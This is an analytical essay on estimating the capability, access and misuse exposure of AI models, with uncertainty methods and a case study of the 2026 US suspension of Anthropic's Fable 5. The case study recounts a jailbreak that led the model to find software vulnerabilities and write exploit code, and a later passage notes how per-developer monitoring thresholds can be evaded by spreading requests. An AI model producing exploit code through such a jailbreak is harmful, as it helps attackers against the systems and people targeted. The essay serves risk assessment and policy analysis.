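When an estimate multiplies two independent inputs, the analyst can find its uncertainty without a simulation by squaring the inputs' percentage uncertainties, adding the squares and taking the square root. For example, ±10% and ±20% combine to about ±22%. Paciornik, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019) warn in *Uncertainties*, an update of the IPCC chapter, that this rule doesn't apply to division and becomes inaccurate above about 30%. The formula for Model X divides by one minus the hosts' share, so the analyst needs the simulation.

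Neither method corrects a bias, an error that pushes the figure in one direction. If the developer knows that 3% of its logged requests are duplicates, the analyst should subtract them before simulating anything. Paciornik and colleagues describe census data as often "precise but inaccurate", and a developer's logs are probably similar, because they may count every request to some products and leave out another product entirely.

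### Why multiplying worst cases overstates the spread

The misuse estimate has more inputs, and they are much less certain. Products built on Model X have a reported 90 million weekly accounts. Dividing by the 1.5 accounts per person found in a survey gives about 60 million people. The table shows the inputs for one kind of harm, breaking into company networks.

| Input | Central value | 90% range |
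|---|---|---|
| People using the model | 60 million | 40 million to 90 million |
| Share who attempt a break-in each year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of attempts that safeguards don't stop | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Share of those that the model materially helps | 50% | 33% to 75% |

The central values multiply to 60 assisted attempts a year. Multiplying the four highest values gives 2,700, and multiplying the four lowest gives 1.3. A simulation that assumes the inputs are independent, and that each is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor, gives a 90% range of about 5 to 710. The product of the four highest values is nearly four times the top of that range.

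Each high value has a 5% chance of being too low, but the chance that the true exposure is above 2,700 is only about 0.6%. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) called this effect "creeping safety" because several cautious inputs produce a result far more cautious than the analyst intended. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) found the effect dramatic in some cases and less notable in others. It is fairly mild for Model X because one input, the share who attempt a break-in, accounts for most of the uncertainty. With four equally uncertain inputs, the product of their high values would have only about a 0.05% chance of being too low.

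Someone who wants a very cautious figure for emergency planning can take one from the simulation, such as the level that exposure has only a 1% chance of exceeding, and will know how cautious it is.

### Errors that come from the same place

The range of 5 to 710 depends on the four inputs being independent. *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995) warns that simulations can be too optimistic when the analyst doesn't know how the inputs are related.

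Two of Model X's inputs are probably related. The developer's abuse team supplied both the share of users who attempt a break-in and the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. If the team misses the most careful attackers, both figures are too low. If those two errors always move together, the 90% range widens to about 3 to 1,300. If all four errors moved together, the range would be 1.3 to 2,700, and the worst-case product would be correct.

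Some linked errors cancel out. If false accounts inflate the number of people but none belong to attackers, they also lower the apparent share who attempt a break-in, so multiplying the two still gives the same number of attackers. A consistent bias also has little effect on a trend. A developer that overcounts by 10% every year will report 11 billion requests and then 22 billion instead of 10 and 20, but will still correctly report that use doubled.

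To estimate Google DeepMind's computing capacity, Epoch AI had to guess DeepMind's share of Google's cloud computing and its share of Google's internal computing. It gave the two guesses a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always move together. When the correlation is unknown, the IPCC suggests running the calculation once with independent inputs and once with fully correlated ones, to see whether the correlation makes much difference to the result.

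Agreement between sources is most misleading when they all repeat a single statement. Suppose a bank's research note, a newspaper and a consultancy all put the hosts' share of Model X at 30%, each with an error of about 10 percentage points. Averaging three independent estimates would reduce the error to about 6 points. But if all three took the figure from a remark by the developer's finance chief, the error is still about 10 points, and their agreement is no evidence that the remark was right.

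The analyst should trace every figure to whoever first produced it and allow for their interests. For example, when Epoch used OpenAI's memo about Anthropic's capacity, it kept the memo's figure of 1.4 gigawatts as roughly the central value but allowed for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

### Finding the figure to seek next

A sensitivity test shows which input is most worth improving. The analyst varies one input across its range, holds the others at their central values, and records how much the result changes.

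| Input varied | Range | Official total per week | Resold requests per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts' share | 20% to 40% | 12.5 to 16.7 billion | 0.38 to 0.50 billion |
| Developer's count | 9.5 to 10.5 billion | 13.6 to 15.0 billion | 0.41 to 0.45 billion |
| Resold share | 1% to 5% | 14.3 billion (no change) | 0.14 to 0.71 billion |

The hosts' share changes the official total by 4.2 billion requests, about three times as much as the developer's count does. An exact count from the developer would narrow the simulated range only from 12.5–16.5 billion to 12.7–16.4 billion, whereas learning that the hosts' share was exactly 30% would narrow it to 13.6–14.9 billion. The hosts' share is therefore the figure to seek next. For estimating the volume of resold requests, better evidence on resale would be more useful.

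For misuse exposure, the most useful figure to find is the share of people who attempt a break-in. Narrowing that share to between one in 300,000 and one in 30,000 would shrink the estimated range from 5–710 to about 14–260.

Rough ranges are enough for a first test of which inputs dominate the result. *Uncertainties*, guidance from the European Environment Agency, cites an exercise in which varying one input's range by a factor of three didn't significantly change the overall uncertainty. Changing the range of a dominant input would have a larger effect, but a rough test is still enough to identify that input. In Epoch's test for Anthropic, raising the share of power used by Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 20% to 80% lowered the capacity estimate by only 15%, so a better figure for that share would do little to improve the estimate.

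Varying one input at a time can miss combinations of inputs. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* describes this approach as the most popular method in published work, but Saltelli (2016) calculates that with ten inputs it leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. Analysts can avoid this by spreading the test values across all combinations. A simulation already does something close to this, so the analyst can check which inputs differ most between its highest and lowest results.

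Even one host's figure would greatly improve the estimate for Model X. If the largest host disclosed that it handled 3 billion requests, and it had between two-thirds and three-quarters of the hosted business, the hosts together would have handled 4 to 4.5 billion. The official total would then be 14 to 14.5 billion, plus or minus the error in the developer's count.

The new figure has to use the same definition of a host. Vantage's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates how requests for Claude Sonnet 5 on OpenRouter were divided on one day in August 2026. Bedrock and Google together handled 33% of the tokens, Anthropic's own API handled 21%, and Claude Platform on AWS handled 46%. The hosts' share is 33% if Claude Platform on AWS counts as Anthropic's own service, since Anthropic operates it, and 79% if it counts as a host. These estimates cover one model on one routing service, so they are weak evidence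 about Claude as a whole.

A developer's share of revenue is a poor estimate of its share of requests. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*, Anthropic received 65.1% of the money customers spent through Vercel's routing service in July 2026 but handled 30% of the volume.

### A usable report

The results for Model X might look like this. All figures are for the week of 9 November 2026 unless the table gives another period.

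| Line | Estimate and 90% range | Definition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, public version | 42% (36–48%) | Share of 200 named security tasks completed, safeguards on, $20 per task | Analyst's tests through the API |
| Capability, restricted version | 61% (55–67%) | Same tasks and budget, for approved customers | Developer's tests, with no outside check |
| Access, requests | 14.3 billion (12.5–16.5 billion) | All official routes | Developer's logs; hosts' share from one executive's remark |
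| Resold requests | 0.43 billion (0.17–0.71 billion) | Already in the line above; moved between countries | Developer's account investigations |
| Requests from restricted customers | Confidential | Already in the total for requests | Developer |
| Access, people | 60 million (40–90 million) | Weekly users, overlap removed | Company counts and one survey |
| Exposure, network break-ins | 60 a year (5–710) | Attempts that the model materially helps | Developer's abuse team; analyst's judgement |
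| Exposure, fraud | Not estimated | – | – |
| Separate line: similar open-weight model | At least 0.4 billion requests | Two hosts only; not in any total above | Hosts' statements |

The labels in place of numbers come from greenhouse gas reporting. *Reporting Guidance and Tables* (Sanz Sánchez, Bhattacharya and Mareckova, 2006) tells countries to fill in every cell, using a label such as "not estimated", "included elsewhere" or "confidential" when there is no number. A reader can then tell an activity that nobody has measured from one that doesn't happen. The separate line also has a precedent in this guidance, under which countries report emissions from fuel for international ships and aircraft but leave them out of the national totals.

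A single score for capability, access and misuse exposure would require a way to convert a completed security task into a weekly user or a break-in, and no agreed conversion factor exists. Emissions reports can give a combined total because scientists have agreed factors for converting a tonne of methane into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Where a gas has no agreed factor, Sanz Sánchez and colleagues tell countries to report it in its own units and leave it out of the total.

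Without agreed factors, the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose one model scores 80 out of 100 for capability and 20 for access, while another scores 40 and 70. With equal weights, the second model leads by 55 to 50, but if capability counts double, the first leads by 60 to 50. Misuse exposure already depends on what a model can do and how many people use it, so adding it to the score would count both twice. An official who has to rank models will need some weights, but they belong in the official's decision, where other people can see and dispute them.

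### Signs of a bad estimate

The first check is whether any total is smaller than the sum of its known parts. If the developer of Model X sees 10 billion requests and one host reports another 3 billion, the total can't be 12.5 billion, the bottom of the original range. The same check would rule out an estimate of Anthropic's cloud sales that exceeds its total revenue.

Two methods may also give results that differ by more than their ranges can explain. Anthropic's prospectus put Claude's cloud sales above Epoch's range, which was based on a faulty profit margin. Averaging the two figures would have hidden that error. Even when two methods agree, as Epoch's did for OpenAI, they may share a source or leave out the same thing.

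Old figures are a problem when they predate the current model's release. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026) reports that daily use of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, grew about 50-fold on Vercel's service in the two weeks after its release. An estimate based on the first day's use would have been far too low two weeks later.

An unknown entered as zero is the hardest error to see, because it looks like a measurement and a spreadsheet will add it like any other number. In the report on Model X, a zero for fraud would suggest that the model helps no fraudsters, when nobody has checked. If the unknown is part of a sum, the analyst should leave it out and write "at least" before the total, as in the line for the open-weight model.

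## What incomplete estimates do to policy

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two AI models because it feared what the models could do. The developer then shut them down for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. Both made their decisions without figures they needed. Companies' safety policies have a similar gap, since several compare a new model's risk with what competitors already offer but don't estimate the total risk.

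### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to a few trusted partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

On Thursday night Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, warned administration officials that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

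Accounts of the next few hours differ. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, based on Politico's reporting, says officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

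At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. Fable was offline for everyone, though Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The department can use such an "is informed" letter to impose a licence requirement on one company without public notice. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says earlier letters usually concerned sales to specific customers and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the department relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, such as Russia and China. But it applied the rule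 to foreigners from everywhere, so a programmer in Canada lost access too. It is also unclear whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export, since the user never receives the model.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products the next day. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft was to follow as quickly as possible.

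In return, Anthropic promised to detect and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change", without defining criteria or offering an appeal. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, so the restored model is slightly less useful to ordinary programmers.

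### The government's reasons

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities and that Anthropic hadn't taken their concerns seriously (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

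Officials also worried about unauthorised Chinese access, according to Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. The evidence for this motive is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautions.

### Who the users were

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An IP address gives a rough location, which would have helped enforce an order against use from abroad, but it doesn't distinguish an American in Chicago from a German there.

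CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. In principle, Anthropic could therefore have complied more narrowly, perhaps by keeping Fable running for US organisations that could vouch for their staff. The approval of selected organisations on 26 June shows that a narrower arrangement was workable, at least for Mythos, but it took two weeks to reach.

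Doing this within hours would have been much harder. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes enforcing a nationality rule on a shared cloud service as impractical. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that the problem extends to internal tools and automated agents that call the model. A US bank's assistant might pass on a foreign contractor's question under the bank's own account. Because a mistake could have brought criminal penalties, shutting everything down on the first night was reasonable. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic could have restored access for some US customers sooner.

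Even with a perfect nationality check, most of Fable's users would probably have lost access. About a fifth of Claude use came from the United States in Anthropic's 2025 figures, and some of those users were presumably foreign nationals. The US share for Fable may have been different.

### What other models could already do

The government and Anthropic also disagreed about whether the jailbreak gave anyone a capability they couldn't get elsewhere. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) claimed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of capability.

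When Anthropic restored the model, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Kimi comes from a Chinese developer, so the US order did not limit access to it.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

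But the tests don't settle whether the jailbreak was dangerous. They suggest that the outputs in Amazon's report were unremarkable, but the same technique might have unlocked harder tasks that only Mythos could do. Officials claimed roughly this, and Anthropic denied it. An official also told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. The official was comparing whole models, while Anthropic was comparing one set of outputs, so both could have been right.

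Resolving the dispute would have required running Amazon's prompts on other public models and trying the jailbreak on Fable with a range of much harder tasks. Neither test would have needed information about users, and a prepared team could probably have had first results within a day or two.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Two of its four criteria match these tests: how much more the jailbreak lets someone do than existing tools do, and how many kinds of attack it works for. The other two are how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and how easily someone could find the jailbreak.

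The comparison with other models mattered more than the users' nationality. Better nationality records would have limited the damage from the order, but a convincing comparison might have shown whether the government was right to issue it.

### How small increases add up

Several developers' safety policies include comparisons with rivals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the policies of twelve companies and found such provisions at Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's newer policy allows it to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a Meta model arguably would not meet it if another company released an equally dangerous model in the same week.

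OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains a similar provision with more conditions. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

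Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of misusers and a rival's stop 70%. If OpenAI lowers its figure to 75%, its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's, but five times as many people get past them. The effect on the overall risk depends on whether the same people get past both companies' safeguards. If everyone who gets past OpenAI's new safeguards could already get past the rival's, the share of determined misusers who get help from at least one company stays at 30%. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, that share rises from about 34% to about 48%. OpenAI can't tell from its own records which case is closer to the truth.

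Anthropic's earlier policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2026 it went further and removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Under the new policy, a pause depends on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change publicly, which Google DeepMind and xAI hadn't done when they weakened their own policies.

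A condition based on a developer's lead is least likely to require a pause when several developers are level, which is also when they have the most reason to rush. Applying it also means comparing the developer's models with rival models that may not have been released. Even when the models are public, a developer can lead under one harness and not under another.

Many small steps can have a large effect. Suppose criminals break into 100 companies a year before any of the models come out. Four developers then release three models each, and each release raises the number of possible break-ins by 10%.

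| Release | Break-ins before | Break-ins after | Increase from this release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 133 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 8 | 195 | 214 | 10% | 114% |
| 12 | 285 | 314 | 10% | 214% |

Every developer can truthfully report that its latest model adds 10%, and after twelve releases there are more than three times as many break-ins.

The main argument for these policies is that marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision. The developer of the twelfth model could prevent only about 29 break-ins by withholding it, which would not bring the total back to 100, and customers would lose the model's benefits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that a fixed threshold could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

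That argument is correct for one release by one company, but each release also sets the baseline for the next. If a competitor holds back only as long as others do, the developer's decision affects more than its own 10%. A developer could report both the increase over today's models and the increase since a fixed date. The second figure would show the total growth, though no company could stop that growth alone.

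The choice of baseline also needs checking. A developer can make its own contribution look small by comparing its model, with safeguards on, to a laboratory score for a rival's model with safeguards off, a version most of the rival's users don't have.

### Limits that apply to one model or one company

A limit for each model has a similar weakness. Suppose a regulator accepts any model with no more than a 1% chance a year of contributing to a particular disaster. With ten models at that limit and independent risks, the chance that at least one contributes is almost 10% a year. With thirty, it is 26%. The regulator may find 1% acceptable but not 26%, yet the rule doesn't require anyone to calculate the total.

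Companies' policies contain little that can be added into a total. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve policies below 25% on stating, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk the company accepts. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a number.

The same problem affects monitoring. If three developers each investigate an account after 50 suspicious requests, someone who sends 40 to each never triggers an investigation, despite sending 120 in all.

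### Where people go when a route closes

When a government or company closes an access route, some of its users move to another. Closing the route therefore prevents less misuse than previously occurred through it.

Suppose 20 would-be attackers a year get past a model's safeguards and the model materially helps half of them. By the earlier formula for exposure, that makes 10 assisted attempts a year. If this route is closed and 16 of the 20 switch to another model that materially helps 40% of them, 6.4 assisted attempts remain. Closing the route therefore prevents 3.6 assisted attempts a year, but an official who looked only at that route would report 10.

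The Fable suspension was an opportunity to measure how much use moves to other models when one is suspended. The Next Web wrote that paying customers had gone elsewhere, but gave no figures. A routing service could compare each customer's daily tokens by model before 12 June, during the suspension and after 1 July. If Fable lost 100 million tokens a day and other models gained 75 million from the same customers, about three-quarters of the use moved. However, the result would mostly describe ordinary customers, and attackers may be more willing to switch.

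The distillation figures include a possible case of displacement between developers. OpenAI cut off API users linked to Alibaba in June 2026, around the time that Alibaba's apparent use of Claude rose sharply. Alibaba may have moved work from OpenAI's models to Claude, although better detection by Anthropic could also explain the rise. Comparing OpenAI's daily counts from before and after the cut-off could help distinguish the two explanations.

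Closing a route can still be useful despite displacement, because attackers may move to a weaker model, lose time or give up. But the same restriction can drive away defenders, so an estimate of its benefit should subtract their losses too.

### What pooled data would supply

Shared misuse reports would show how many malicious actors use several developers' models, and where they go after a ban. Some developers have already committed to sharing information. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 90% for their commitments, but seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less. These scores measure written promises, which may not match practice.

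If developers share names or account details, one company's mistake could lead every developer to ban the same person. Sharing these details could also distort estimates based on the overlap between companies' lists. Sharing only methods and totals is less risky, but it is less useful for tracking one actor across companies.

A trusted third party could count, across companies, how many people use at least one service and the total use on each route. Companies would have to adopt common definitions and give an outsider commercially sensitive figures, and the counts would still exclude downloaded copies. This burden would be easier to justify for a quarterly count than for a constantly updated database.

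The same body could compare models when someone reports a jailbreak. In the Fable case, that comparison would have been more useful than a user count. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has relevant experience. According to Anthropic, it tested Fable's safeguards before and after the new classifier. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so a separate body might be more credible in a dispute. CAISI's budget is also a problem. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, joked that it was less than the basketball player Jalen Brunson earns in two weeks.

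If hosts checked their customers, they would learn the nationality or ownership of account holders. Anthropic has already changed its privacy policy so that it may collect citizenship data, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). A host could check a company once and let it vouch for its employees, which would be cheaper than checking each employee's passport. The host still wouldn't know who was using the account, and someone with a stolen login would pass the check.

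These checks would also exclude some legitimate users. In *Cut Off*, an essay written before the order, Leicht expects developers to demand much more information from customers. He worries that start-ups, consumers and foreign governments will get only limited products while a few approved firms use the full models. The harm would then include work that people outside the approved group could no longer do, as well as the burden of the checks themselves.

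External evaluators working inside a company could report how often its safeguards fail and check its misuse counts against the underlying records. Anthropic has promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators before it releases models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference. Evaluators need access to secrets, take up staff time and may delay a release.

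An evaluator inside one company sees only that company's models. Evaluators at several companies could use the same tests and exchange limited results, such as whether any unreleased model is well ahead of the others. Anthropic's condition for pausing depends on that information, but even a vague answer could help competitors decide when to speed up.

### When a better estimate changes a decision

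A better estimate is worth producing only if a plausible result would change what somebody does. Model X, a hypothetical model estimated to assist 5 to 710 break-in attempts a year, can illustrate a case where a better estimate would change someone's actions and one where it would not.

Suppose each assisted attempt causes $1 million of damage on average. The developer is considering a classifier that costs $500,000 a year, including the inconvenience to users, and would stop half of the assisted attempts. The government is considering an 18-day suspension that would cost customers $5 million. In both cases, only 36% of the harm removed from Model X is prevented, because the rest is displaced.

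| Decision | Cost | Harm prevented, exposure of 5–710 a year | Harm prevented, exposure of 14–260 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the classifier for a year | $0.5 million | $0.9–128 million | $2.5–47 million |
| Suspend the model for 18 days | $5 million | $0.09–12.6 million | $0.25–4.6 million |

The developer should add the classifier now rather than wait for better data, because its benefit exceeds its cost across the whole of the rough range.

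The rough range is too wide to decide whether to suspend the model, since the benefit could be anywhere from far below the cost to more than twice the cost. Better evidence about how many users attempt a break-in would narrow the exposure to 14 to 260 attempts a year, as calculated earlier. The benefit would then be below $5 million even at the top of the range, and on these figures the government should leave the model running.

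This calculation covers ordinary break-ins only. If the suspension also removed a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack costing $10 billion, its expected benefit would rise by $10 million, enough to justify the suspension. The government would then need to know whether Model X could help with such an attack when other models couldn't, and a more accurate count of ordinary break-ins would hardly affect the decision.
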